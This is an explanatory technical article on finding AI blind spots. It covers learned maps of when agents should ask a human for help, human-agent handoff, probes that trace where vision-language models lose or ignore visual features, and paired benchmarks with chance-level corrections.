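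Errors are also harder to define for an agent that acts. A photograph of a dog has one correct label, but a driver approaching a junction can brake a little earlier or later, and both may be fine. An agent that chooses a different action from an expert is therefore not necessarily wrong. The oracle's verdicts are also harder to use, because the oracle judges real states and the agent can only link each verdict to what it observed. The ambulance and the big white car look the same to the agent, so verdicts about them are grouped together.

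Ramakrishnan and colleagues designed their 2018 method for these conditions. It produces a map of the probability that each observation is a blind spot. The agent acts as before but asks for help wherever the map predicts a blind spot. The researchers prefer this to retraining the agent on the oracle's feedback, because a retrained agent would still have to treat the ambulance and the car alike.

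### What the oracle's labels prove

As in the earlier example of the thousand white cars, one "unacceptable" label for the agent's own action proves a blind spot, while "acceptable" labels only make a blind spot less likely. If the agent's action is unacceptable in a share q of the real states behind an observation, the probability that n independent labels are all "acceptable" is (1 − q)ⁿ. If one in a thousand big white vehicles is an ambulance, a thousand labelled vehicles have a 37 percent chance of including no ambulance. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 labels.

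The oracle can give feedback in several ways, which differ in cost and reliability:

- Corrections: the agent acts while the oracle watches, and the oracle interrupts any unacceptable action and supplies another. The labels are direct verdicts on the agent's behaviour, but someone has to supervise it constantly.
- Demonstrations: the oracle performs the task, and the agent compares each action with what it would have done. It records every disagreement as "unacceptable", although its own action may have been fine. This costs the oracle less effort but produces false alarms.
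- Reviewed demonstrations: the oracle goes through the disagreements afterwards and says which of the agent's actions would have been acceptable. This removes the false alarms.

For comparison, the researchers also collected labels in randomly chosen states, though they doubt that a person could realistically give feedback that way.

### Turning labels into a map

The next step is to decide which of the labelled observations are blind spots. For this, the researchers use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method from 1979 for estimating how often observers make mistakes. Let α be the share of observations that are blind spots, b the rate at which blind spots receive "unacceptable" labels, and s the rate at which safe observations receive them. For an observation with u "unacceptable" and v "acceptable" labels,

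P(blind spot) = α bᵘ(1 − b)ᵛ ÷ [α bᵘ(1 − b)ᵛ + (1 − α) sᵘ(1 − s)ᵛ].

Nobody knows α, b or s in advance. The algorithm starts with a rough guess about each observation, based on its average label, and estimates the three rates from those guesses. It then uses the rates to improve the guesses and repeats the cycle until the values settle.

Suppose α is 0.2 and b is 0.3, and an observation has one "unacceptable" and four "acceptable" labels. If the labels come from demonstrations and s is 0.1, the probability of a blind spot is 22 percent, because the one "unacceptable" label could easily be a false alarm. With corrections, safe observations never receive an "unacceptable" label, so the researchers fix s at 0 and the probability becomes 100 percent. If all five labels from corrections were "acceptable", the probability would still be 4 percent.

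Most observations have no labels, so the researchers train a classifier on the labelled ones to cover the rest, giving more weight to those whose status is more certain. Blind spots are usually rare, so a classifier could achieve high accuracy by labelling everything safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are the same size. This makes the classifier overestimate how common blind spots are. To correct it, they set aside 30 percent of the data and use it to choose the probability threshold at which the share of predicted blind spots matches the share in the training data.

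The classifier receives only what the agent observes, so the method has to assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent can see. If the agent cannot recognise ambulances but they tend to be large and white, the map can mark large white vehicles as risky, though the agent will also ask for help near some harmless vans. If ambulances came in every size and colour, nothing in the agent's observations would separate risky traffic from safe traffic.

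### Two games with an invisible feature

The researchers tested the method on two computer games, each with a training version and a changed version that stood in for the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle at the bottom of the screen and earns more the closer it is to a falling fruit. In the changed version, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. The agent earns more by moving away from bad fruit, and loses 100 points if it is directly underneath. It cannot see whether a fruit is bad, but it can see where the fruit is falling, so the assumption about correlation holds.

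In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. Training rewards it for flying high and then swooping down to the gap. In the changed version, some pipes are copper, but the agent cannot see which ones. It should approach these low, and it loses 100 points if it flies high.

The oracle was a program with access to the missing feature. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the more serious mistakes.

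The researchers scored the maps by F1, which combines the share of predicted blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots that the map predicts. A perfect map scores 1. In Catcher with a strict oracle, maps learned from random states scored about 0.99, while those learned from demonstrations scored about 0.48. Corrections did no better than demonstrations, because a strict oracle interrupts every departure from the best action and so keeps the agent close to the expert's route. With a lenient oracle, which lets the agent get closer to danger before interrupting, corrections scored 0.52 on unlabelled observations, compared with 0.27 for demonstrations and 0.15 for reviewed demonstrations.

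A map's F1 does not show how well an agent performs when it uses the map to ask for help. The researchers therefore let agents play the changed games and ask the oracle for the best action at each predicted blind spot. These are the results for FlappyBird:

| When the agent asked | Reward, strict oracle | States in which it asked | Reward, lenient oracle | States in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
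| Never | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Always | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Map from corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Map from demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |

With a lenient oracle, the agent that had learned from corrections asked in only 14 percent of states but closed 58 percent of the gap between never asking and always asking. It still made many serious mistakes, which may be partly because the researchers gave missed blind spots and unnecessary questions equal weight when they trained the classifier. They note that a different threshold would suit cases where errors are more harmful. If a mistake loses C points and a question loses k, the agent should ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above k/C. When a mistake loses 100 points and a question loses 1, that threshold is 1 percent. A developer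 needs accurate probabilities to apply this rule, and a classifier trained on rebalanced data does not automatically provide them.

### Why expert demonstrations miss the dangerous states

An expert at Catcher moves away from bad fruit, so its demonstrations rarely show the paddle near bad fruit. An agent that has learned to chase all fruit ends up in those states. Similarly, a skilled driver who pulls over as soon as an ambulance comes into view never demonstrates what to do when an ambulance is stuck behind the car.

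This also explains the poor result for reviewed demonstrations in FlappyBird. At the start of the approach to a copper pipe, the expert flies low and the agent would fly higher. The lenient oracle accepts the agent's action because nothing bad has happened yet. The map therefore marks this point as safe, and the agent climbs without asking until it reaches heights that no demonstration covered. The oracle's verdicts were correct, but the map contained no information about where the accepted actions would lead.

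Without the review, the map marks the early disagreement as a blind spot, which is a false alarm but makes the agent ask while it is still low. This account explains why reviewed demonstrations gave so little protection, but does not fully explain a score below that of never asking. The researchers report no error ranges for these rewards, so some of the difference between −373 and −316 may be due to chance.

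Corrections have a milder form of the same problem. The oracle steers the agent away before it reaches the most dangerous states, so those states receive no labels. If the agent later starts a game in one of them, it has not learned to ask for help there. In Catcher with a lenient oracle, agents trained on corrections therefore earned less reward than agents trained on unreviewed demonstrations, which asked for help more often.

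In their 2020 journal version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues address this gap by estimating which observations tend to follow one another. When the oracle interrupts the agent, the method also labels as "unacceptable" the next few observations the agent would probably have reached. This improved the reward in both games without letting the agent enter the dangerous states. However, the copied labels can mark some safe observations as blind spots. Adding corrections to an existing set of demonstrations also helped.

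A less skilled demonstrator can provide more useful labels than an expert. The researchers simulated an oracle that chose at random among the acceptable actions instead of always taking the best. In Catcher, with 50,000 labels, this change raised the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene step from 48 to 93 percent. With expert demonstrations, the agent and the oracle never disagreed in the parts of the game that matched training, and the algorithm wrongly labelled everything else as blind spots. The more varied demonstrations produced some disagreement everywhere, which made the higher rate in real blind spots easier to detect.

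With this better information, the agent's reward nevertheless fell from 44.9 to −9.7, because the algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were. That raised the threshold, so the agent asked in 15 percent of states instead of 29 percent. The researchers got better results by using a third of the labels on expert demonstrations, to get a cautious estimate of how common blind spots are, and the rest on varied demonstrations, to locate them. A developer who checks only how well a map classifies observations would miss this kind of failure, which appears only when the agent uses the map.

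These experiments show how the kind of feedback affects the map, but they give little evidence of how hard the method would be to use outside a game. In Catcher, the agent observes three numbers, and the simulated oracle never tired or responded late. The researchers point out that a person's correction may arrive after the agent has moved on, which could attach the label to the wrong action.

### Handing control between a human and an agent

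The 2018 method relies on an oracle that knows the right action. In their 2019 study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues drop this assumption and assume that the human has blind spots too. They imagine a car trained in a simulator without ambulances and a human who recognises ambulances but has rarely driven near large trucks, so each should drive in situations where the other is likely to fail.

The method learns one map of blind spots for the agent and another for the human. The agent performs best in the simulator, so if the human's predicted action there is much worse than the agent's, the method records a human blind spot. When the two disagree in the human's demonstrations, either could be wrong. The method attributes the disagreement to the agent if the situation contains a feature that the human appears to use and the agent ignores, such as the presence of an ambulance. Otherwise, it treats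 the disagreement as a human error.

Simulator data is plentiful and demonstrations are scarce, so simply combining them would make human blind spots look far too common. The method corrects for this by estimating three shares of the real world: agent blind spots (αₐ), human blind spots (αₕ) and situations that both can handle (αₙ). It assumes that the simulator contains only human blind spots and situations that both can handle, and that the demonstrations contain only agent blind spots and situations that both can handle. This gives three equations:

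- αₕ ÷ (αₕ + αₙ) = the share of human blind spots in the simulator data
- αₐ ÷ (αₐ + αₙ) = the share of agent blind spots in the demonstrations
- αₐ + αₕ + αₙ = 1

If the first share is 20 percent and the second is 40 percent, about 13 percent of the real world consists of human blind spots, 35 percent of agent blind spots, and 52 percent of situations both can handle.

During the task, the method compares the two maps at every step and gives control to whichever party is less likely to be in a blind spot. If they are equal, the agent acts. The researchers tested this on a version of Catcher and on a simulated three-lane motorway, using a trained program in place of the human. In both, the combination scored much higher than either party alone and came close to the best possible hand-off. When the simulated human also made random mistakes, the method did better than a hand-off policy optimised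 for a human who made none, because it relied more on the agent.

Choosing the right features was essential. In one driving test, the trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. A version of the method that used every feature classified the red trees as a sign of agent blind spots and always gave the human control. Detecting that a situation differs from training is therefore not enough, because most differences don't affect what the agent should do.

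The method also cannot handle cases where the human and the agent are both in a blind spot, because it always gives control to one of them and has no option to slow down or stop. It still depends on features that correlate with what the agent cannot perceive. In the paper's example, a noisy feature that can identify 30 percent of ambulances would let the agent hand over control in those cases but not in the rest.

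### What should trigger a request for help

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, later compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask for help. The agents had mastered their training tasks alone, then faced unfamiliar ones where they could ask a simulated expert but incurred a penalty for doing so. The 19 test environments included grid puzzles, video games and robot manipulation. Some methods asked when the agent's confidence was low, others when the input looked unusual, and one asked at random with a tuned probability. No method was the best in more than 3 environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several.

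To find out which information was useful, Danesh and colleagues also trained request policies with full access to the expert and the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies did better with the agent's raw observations in their input than with only its internal signals. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not develop useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. This supports learning a separate map from observations, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues did. However, the benchmark mostly tests unfamiliar situations, and when two states look identical, raw observations can help only through correlated features.

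Another possible trigger is a supervisor's past behaviour. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an agent that learns to predict when a human would step in and asks for help at those moments. It needed fewer interventions than competing methods in simulated driving and grid tasks, though the study involved no real human supervisors. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) instead requests a human takeover based on a general-purpose model's estimates of the robot's progress, which avoids recalibrating the trigger as the robot improves. But a car can make good progress while driving past an ambulance, so a progress monitor would probably miss that blind spot unless the monitor itself could recognise the ambulance.

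Asking for help is useful only if the human can improve the outcome. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's policy for requesting help on records of how helpful past interventions had been and how much progress the robot made alone. They tested it in simulation and then with people supervising a physical robot. The policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse.

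Agents built on language models can ask questions in ordinary words, but they often don't. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could get the missing information by asking a simulated human a relevant question.

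When Claude Opus 4.6 received all the information at the start, it solved 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39 percent, the best result among the four models tested. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17 percent. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10 percent when it had to ask. Newer models have since replaced these four, so the gap may now be smaller.

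Opus had to start working to notice most of the gaps. On the database tasks, it asked questions about 61 percent of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. These gaps are easier to find than the ambulance, because an agent that looks carefully can see that a definition is missing.

A language model's requests for help may also depend on the wrong signal. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models asked for help more often when their confidence was low, but responded only weakly when the expert's accuracy rose from 60 to 95 percent. A model that asks mainly when its confidence score is low will not ask about unknown unknowns.

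Training can make an agent better at deciding when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using a reward that combined the share of gaps it asked about with the share of its questions that were relevant. Rewarding only the first would encourage the model to ask about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, with 8 percent of them relevant, gets a combined score of 14.5 percent. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. The simulated human knew every missing answer, so the reward could count the gaps that the model had overlooked. To train an agent this way for a real blind spot, a developer needs an oracle that can also identify the gaps the agent overlooks.

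## Telling whether information is missing, discarded or unused

To repair a failure, a developer needs to know its cause as well as where it occurs, because different causes can produce the same wrong answer. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a car's vision-language model that answers "green" when shown a red traffic light. If the camera washed out the colour, the car needs a better camera or another source of the information, such as a radio signal from the light. If the colour reached the model but the encoder (the network that turns the picture into numbers) dropped it, the model needs a better encoder. If the encoder kept the colour but the rest of the model didn't use it, more training may be enough.

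It makes sense to check the stages in order, because later processing cannot restore what an earlier stage has discarded. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. Let W be the fact that matters, X the system's input, Z the encoder's output and Y the answer. If each stage works only from the output of the one before, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X),

where I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. If two pictures have exactly the same encoder output, for example, they are aliased for the language model behind the encoder, however capable it is.

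The principle applies only to information that is completely gone. A model with no access to colour can still recognise a red light if it can tell that the top lamp is lit. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual features in three models by blocking part of the processing that relates regions of a picture to one another, but the language model largely made up for it. This is consistent with the principle because the language model still received the regions and could relate them itself.

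Not every model has a separate encoder to replace. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) studies models that receive lightly processed pieces of an image directly. These models form something like an encoder in their early and middle layers, so if those layers discard a feature, a developer has to retrain part of the model instead of replacing a component.

### Inspecting the input

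The easiest test is to look at what the system receives after any cropping, resizing or conversion. For example, if software shrinks each photograph first, a person can try to read a road sign in the shrunken copy. If nobody can read it, the system probably can't either.

A feature of text can be obvious to a person but hidden from a language model. Most language models receive text as numbers rather than letters, because a program called a tokeniser first cuts it into common word pieces, or tokens, and replaces each with a number. "Strawberry" might become "straw" and "berry", and the two numbers for these tokens do not show how many r's the word has. A model can learn a token's spelling from training texts that spell words out, but it is then recalling the spelling, not reading it from the input.

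Hidden spelling differs from the ambulance that looks like a white car because different spellings produce different tokens, so the model can in principle learn to tell them apart. To test whether tokens are causing an error, a developer can put spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts the letters correctly, the form of the input was probably the problem. A tool that counts letters in the original text avoids this problem.

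A system given a missing input may still discard it or fail to use it. A voice assistant that works from a written transcript has no access to the speaker's tone, and adding the audio may not fix this. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech-recognition encoders discard the rhythm and melody of speech in their late layers, and that the model does not use what remains. In one test the paper cites, where the transcript contradicted the tone of voice, twelve audio models scored between 6 and 31 percent, and their answers agreed with the transcript 64 percent of the time.

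### Comparing two encoders

If the input contains the feature, the encoder may have discarded it. One way to look for such losses is to find pairs of pictures that one encoder represents almost identically and another represents differently. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, with DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. From two large image collections, they took pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

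The researchers then examined the pairs, worked out what CLIP had apparently overlooked, and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures. People got 95.7 percent of the questions right, which would be about 92 percent of pairs if their errors were independent. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP, got 24.7 percent of pairs right. GPT-4V, one of the strongest models of 2023, did better but was still more than 50 percentage points below people.

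A model with no information about the difference between the two pictures can expect to get at most 25 percent of pairs right, the same as random guessing. It has the same probability p of answering "left" for both pictures, so it gets the pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. If it always gives the same answer, it scores 0. Scores between 0 and 25 percent are therefore hard to interpret, because a model could rise from 0 to 25 percent by answering more randomly.

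Tong and colleagues blamed CLIP and tried adding DINOv2's features to two versions of LLaVA. The older version's score rose from 5.5 to 16.7 percent, still below chance. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 24.7 to 28.0 percent, a gain of five pairs. Raising the resolution of the older version's images moved its score only from 5.5 to 6.0 percent, so low resolution was probably not its main problem.

The researchers also found that models built on CLIP did badly on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7 across nine kinds. But with only nine data points, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The scores for each kind are also unreliable. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) advises against interpreting them individually because the CLIP version of the test has only 15 pairs per kind, so one pair changes a score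 by 6.67 points.

Newer research models do somewhat better. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 38.3 percent with the newer encoder SigLIP 2, 26.7 percent with DINOv2 and 26.0 percent with CLIP. The paper's own training method, LaVer, raised these to 43.7, 28.0 and 37.0 percent. The 11-point gain with CLIP suggests that poor training, and not only the choice of encoder, had held the model back. (These scores may not follow the original rule, since 38.3 percent of 150 pairs is not a whole number of pairs.)

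High similarity is also weak evidence that an encoder has discarded anything. Two embeddings of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, and a later network may amplify that difference. The comparison uses a single embedding for each picture, whereas LLaVA's language model receives several hundred for different parts of it. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) found that models that generate text can perceive more than CLIP does with the same vision encoder, so the encoder must preserve some details that CLIP misses.

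The thresholds are also a matter of choice. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) used 0.9 and 0.55 for the same two encoders and kept the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. Both studies used the comparison to produce candidates, and people then wrote the questions. The method works well for this because it quickly finds pictures worth testing, but another test is needed to show what happened to the missing detail.

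### Training a probe

A probe tests more directly whether a feature survived. The developer trains it on activations from one stage of the model, using examples with known answers, and then tests it on new examples. For some tasks, the developer can simply compare activations, without training a probe.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with their own encoders. In one task, the first picture has a dot on an animal's left leg and the second has four dots, one of which is on another animal's left leg. The full model has to name the matching dot. To test the encoder alone, the researchers picked the dot whose activations were most similar to those of the first. Only one of the six tasks, judging depth, required them to train anything on top of the encoder. They also ran the full model with a blank image, to find out how well it did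 by guessing. These are the results for a model that used DINOv2:

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
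| Find the object that differs | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On four of the six tasks, the full model did little or no better with the picture than without it. Models with three other encoders showed a similar drop, as did the widely used Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five tasks, but the model built on it was never the best full model. A developer who compared only full models would therefore have rejected the encoder that kept the most relevant information.

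Fu and colleagues then looked for where the models went wrong. The features remained readable through most of the later layers, so the information had not disappeared. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. They then trained the encoder, the language model, and the layer that connects them separately, each on 5,000 examples and with the same number of adjustable parameters. On most tasks, training the language model helped most. In the matching tasks, it also increased the model's attention to the dots.

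This suggests that the models had the information but did not use it. However, Fu and colleagues say the language model in their main set-up was frozen while the connecting layer learned from pictures. A language model that has never adapted to pictures has the most to gain from training, so the comparison may exaggerate how much of the failure is due to the language model. The researchers used this training to locate the fault and do not recommend it as a general fix. They also found that when InternVL's encoder could not do a task, the full model could not do it either, as expected from the data processing inequality.

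### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the feature. The probe may even have succeeded without relying on the picture. If the question mentions a banana, a probe on the language model's activations might predict "yellow" because bananas usually are. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work by Liao and colleagues, who found that probes can overstate how far a model relies on an image unless researchers repeat the test with the image removed. If the probe still predicts "yellow" from a blank picture, its prediction is based on the usual colour of bananas.

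A probe can also succeed by luck, especially with few examples. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 encoders, including those in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure how well it could score when there was nothing to learn. A probe trained on the unshuffled answers counted as above chance only if it beat 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

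A failed probe does not show that the feature is absent either. The probes in that study used features averaged over the whole picture, which can hide where things are. The paper therefore treats a score close to the shuffled ones as a sign that these probes recovered little, not as proof that the information is missing. Fu and colleagues similarly point out that a language model may extract a feature by a method that the probe does not use.

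A probe's result also depends on which layer it reads. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the information needed to separate objects in a picture builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. A probe near the end could therefore fail even though the model had the information earlier and may already have used it. Before concluding that a feature is gone, a developer should try several layers and more than one kind of probe.

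Veikherman and colleagues allow for imperfect probes by calculating a range instead of a single estimate. Their probe gives M = 1 when it detects evidence for the right answer and M = 0 when it does not. To find out how it behaves when evidence is weak, they add visual noise to the object in question. Let m be the share of the model's errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and n the same share after they add the noise. They assume that when the evidence is truly absent, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy pictures. If a share r of the errors truly lacks evidence, then

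m ≥ r × n, so r ≤ m ÷ n.

The model had the evidence but did not use it in at least 1 − m/n of its errors, where m is the share of errors in which the probe found no evidence and n is the same share with noise. For LLaVA, m was 15.6 percent, and the researchers' lower bound of 77.5 percent implies that n was about 69 percent. The bound depends on the assumption about noise, and the results cover only colour, material and shape in two models with about 7 billion parameters each.

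To find out whether a model can use a feature, researchers have to change something inside it and observe the answer. Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the relevant object. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, although the corrections in the second group suggest that the probe missed some evidence or that the extra attention sometimes corrected an answer by chance. The method also requires someone to mark the object first. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found that the parts of an image that most influence an answer often lie outside the object, so a probe or repair confined to the object may miss them.

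### Where current models lose visual information

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) is one of several recent studies that follow a feature from stage to stage. It tested two models on recognising objects in photographs, with probes at several points in each. In InstructBLIP, the probes scored 98.0 percent on the encoder's output, 98.6 percent after the connecting layer and 95.0 percent on the language model's response activations, but only 70.0 percent of the written answers were right. In the older BLIP-2, probe accuracy had already fallen to 57.6 percent at the response activations, and 38.0 percent of the written answers were right. The two models therefore failed at different points, although their encoders did equally well.

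Most of the 2026 studies also locate the main fault after the encoder. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models can judge the slant of a surface from its texture, and traced the failure in four models to the point where visual features enter the language model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* used both probes and activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes. In the larger models among the ten it tested, copying only the image activations produced the full effect, so those activations can influence the answer.

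Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) selected 83 cases in which altering the picture hardly affected the answers of the model Qwen3-VL. Probes on the encoders of six models distinguished altered pictures from originals with 72 to 79 percent accuracy. The paper subtracts the share of answers that changed from this accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. But a probe that guesses between two equally common options is right half the time, so even an encoder that registered nothing would produce a gap of about 50 points. An encoder may also register a change in the picture without keeping the detail needed to answer the question.

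When a model has a feature but does not use it, training can help in unexpected ways. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models did much worse with unnamed shapes than with named ones, although probes found enough information about both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for the unnamed shapes narrowed the gap substantially. The models could then match shapes by name, which improves their answers but may not help them tell apart two shapes that share a name.

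Encoders do lose some features. *Response Wide Shut?* found that they captured the arrangement of objects poorly, which limited the models' understanding of space. The evidence that most errors come from unused information is therefore strongest for object properties such as colour and shape, and developers whose systems have to judge positions should not rely on it.

### Inferring the gap from behaviour

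Probes require access to a model's activations, but an observer of a commercial model or a human operator may have only a record of actions. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* starts from such a record. The observer must also know the real state of the world and the best action in each state. From these, the observer tries to infer which features the actor cannot perceive and how often it acts at random. The rate of random action, called execution noise, represents carelessness, lack of practice and similar faults.

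The method assumes that the actor fills in any feature it cannot perceive, then takes the best action for that imagined state with probability 1 − η and a random action with probability η. It compares how well each combination of blind spots b and noise η explains the recorded data D:

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) × P(D | b, η).

The paper's simulated agent, which cannot tell red from green, has to collect green objects and avoid red ones. Suppose an agent has four possible moves and chooses the one it considers best 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the four at random. If it perceives colour, it would move towards a red object only 2.5 percent of the time. If it assumes the object is green, it would do so 92.5 percent of the time. Observing one such move therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is colour-blind rather than normally sighted by 37.

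After 100 recorded actions, the method gave 70 percent probability to the correct answer, that the agent perceived its distance from the object but not the object's colour. It also gave about 80 percent probability to the agent acting as if objects were green. But it estimated execution noise at 40 percent when the truth was 10 percent. The researchers explain that a high noise level can account for almost any behaviour. Since 40 percent was the highest value they allowed, the estimate might otherwise have been higher.

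The method could identify the blind spot despite this error because the same move still favours colour-blindness by a factor of 7 even at 40 percent noise. Fixing the noise at almost zero worked worse because mistakes could then be explained only by blind spots. When the agent acted at random 30 percent of the time, the method inferred blind spots that did not exist. Estimating the noise therefore helps to find the blind spot, but the estimate is a poor basis for deciding how much an actor would benefit from practice.

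The researchers also had people prepare dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar were impossible to tell apart. About 7 percent of their actions were errors caused by confusing the two, and about 17 percent were other mistakes. The method identified exactly the right pair of ingredients about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing. It also correctly inferred that people mistook the salt for sugar.

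Behaviour alone cannot show at which stage a feature was lost. An agent whose camera records no colour, one whose encoder discards it and one that ignores it can all act in exactly the same way. The method can tell a developer that colour is the problem, and the other tests can then help to find out why:

| Test | Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Give a person the system's exact input | The person cannot answer either | Missing input |
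| Change the form of the input, such as by spacing out letters | The answer becomes correct | Input hides the feature |
| Compare two encoders | Only the system's encoder gives both pictures nearly the same embedding | Possibly discarded; needs a probe |
| Probe several stages | The feature is readable early, but several kinds of probe fail later | Discarded between those stages, unless the model has already used it |
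| Probe several stages | The feature is readable throughout, but the answer is wrong | Unused |
| Increase attention to the feature | The answer becomes correct | Unused |
| Analyse behaviour alone | Errors depend consistently on one feature | Missing, discarded or unused |
| Analyse behaviour alone | Errors follow no pattern | Execution noise |

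## Building a test for a known gap

Once a developer knows which feature a system misses, they can measure how often it fails for that reason, before and after a repair, to see whether the repair worked. A good test uses pairs of items that differ only in that feature, and gives credit only when the model gets both right. A collection of hard questions is a poor test because a model can fail a hard question for many reasons and can pass one by guessing.

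### Pairs that differ in one feature

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for changes over time in short videos. Each item has two videos and two questions. For example, a girl walking through a park gradually speeds up in one video and slows down in the other. One question asks whether she speeds up, and the other asks whether she slows down. The model answers each question about each video in a separate trial, making four trials per item. The correct answer to each question changes from one video to the other, so the model can't work it out from the scenery or the wording alone.

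The researchers had GPT-5 draft the descriptions and questions, then filmed, simulated or found videos to match. Two people independently checked that the videos in each pair showed the same objects and background, that they differed only in the intended way, and that the questions were clear. The researchers kept an item only if both checkers approved every part, which left 600 items. These checks matter because a model could use an unnoticed second difference to answer correctly. For example, if the clips of people speeding up also tended to be shorter, a model could pass by using the length.

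For the driving agent, a pair would show the same street and the same white vehicle, once with an ambulance's markings and once without. The agent passes if it pulls over for the ambulance and drives on past the plain vehicle. An agent that cannot perceive the markings fails every pair if it always responds to the same input in the same way.

The way of counting makes a large difference to the scores:

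| | Single answers | One question, both videos | One video, both questions | All four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 60.2% | 66.0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 58.5% | 67.2% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 30.6% | 38.5% | 13.6% |
| Keye-VL-1.5 | 55.6% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 6.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro seems to follow changes over time fairly well when judged by single answers, but it got all four answers right for fewer than half of the items. Keye-VL-1.5, a small open model, did slightly better than a coin toss on single answers, but worse than a coin toss when it had to answer the same question correctly for both videos, because it often gave the same answer to both.

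The score also depends on which answers the developer pairs. Suppose a model ignores the two videos and always answers that the girl speeds up and does not slow down. It gets both questions right for one video and both wrong for the other. If it gets credit for a video only when both answers are right, it scores 50 percent, although random guessing would score only 25. If it gets credit for a question only when it answers correctly for both videos, it scores 0. A developer testing whether a model perceives a difference should therefore require correct answers to the same question on both sides of the difference.

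As the previous section showed, a model with no information about the difference can expect to pass at most 25 percent of such pairs. Requiring all four answers lowers this further. If the model answers "yes" to the two questions with probabilities p and q, whichever video it receives, it gets all four right with probability

p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) ≤ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16,

or about 6.3 percent.

### Stating the chance level

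A score means little without the score that guessing would produce. If a model knows the answer to some items and guesses the rest, the share it knows is

k = (s − c) ÷ (1 − c),

where s is its score and c is the chance level. For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives (0.482 − 0.063) ÷ 0.937, or about 45 percent of the items. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it gives about 8 percent. The formula assumes random guesses, and a model with a fixed habit of answering can score below chance. (Counting only correct answers also rewards guessing over admitting doubt, which scoring rules that penalise wrong answers are meant to correct.)

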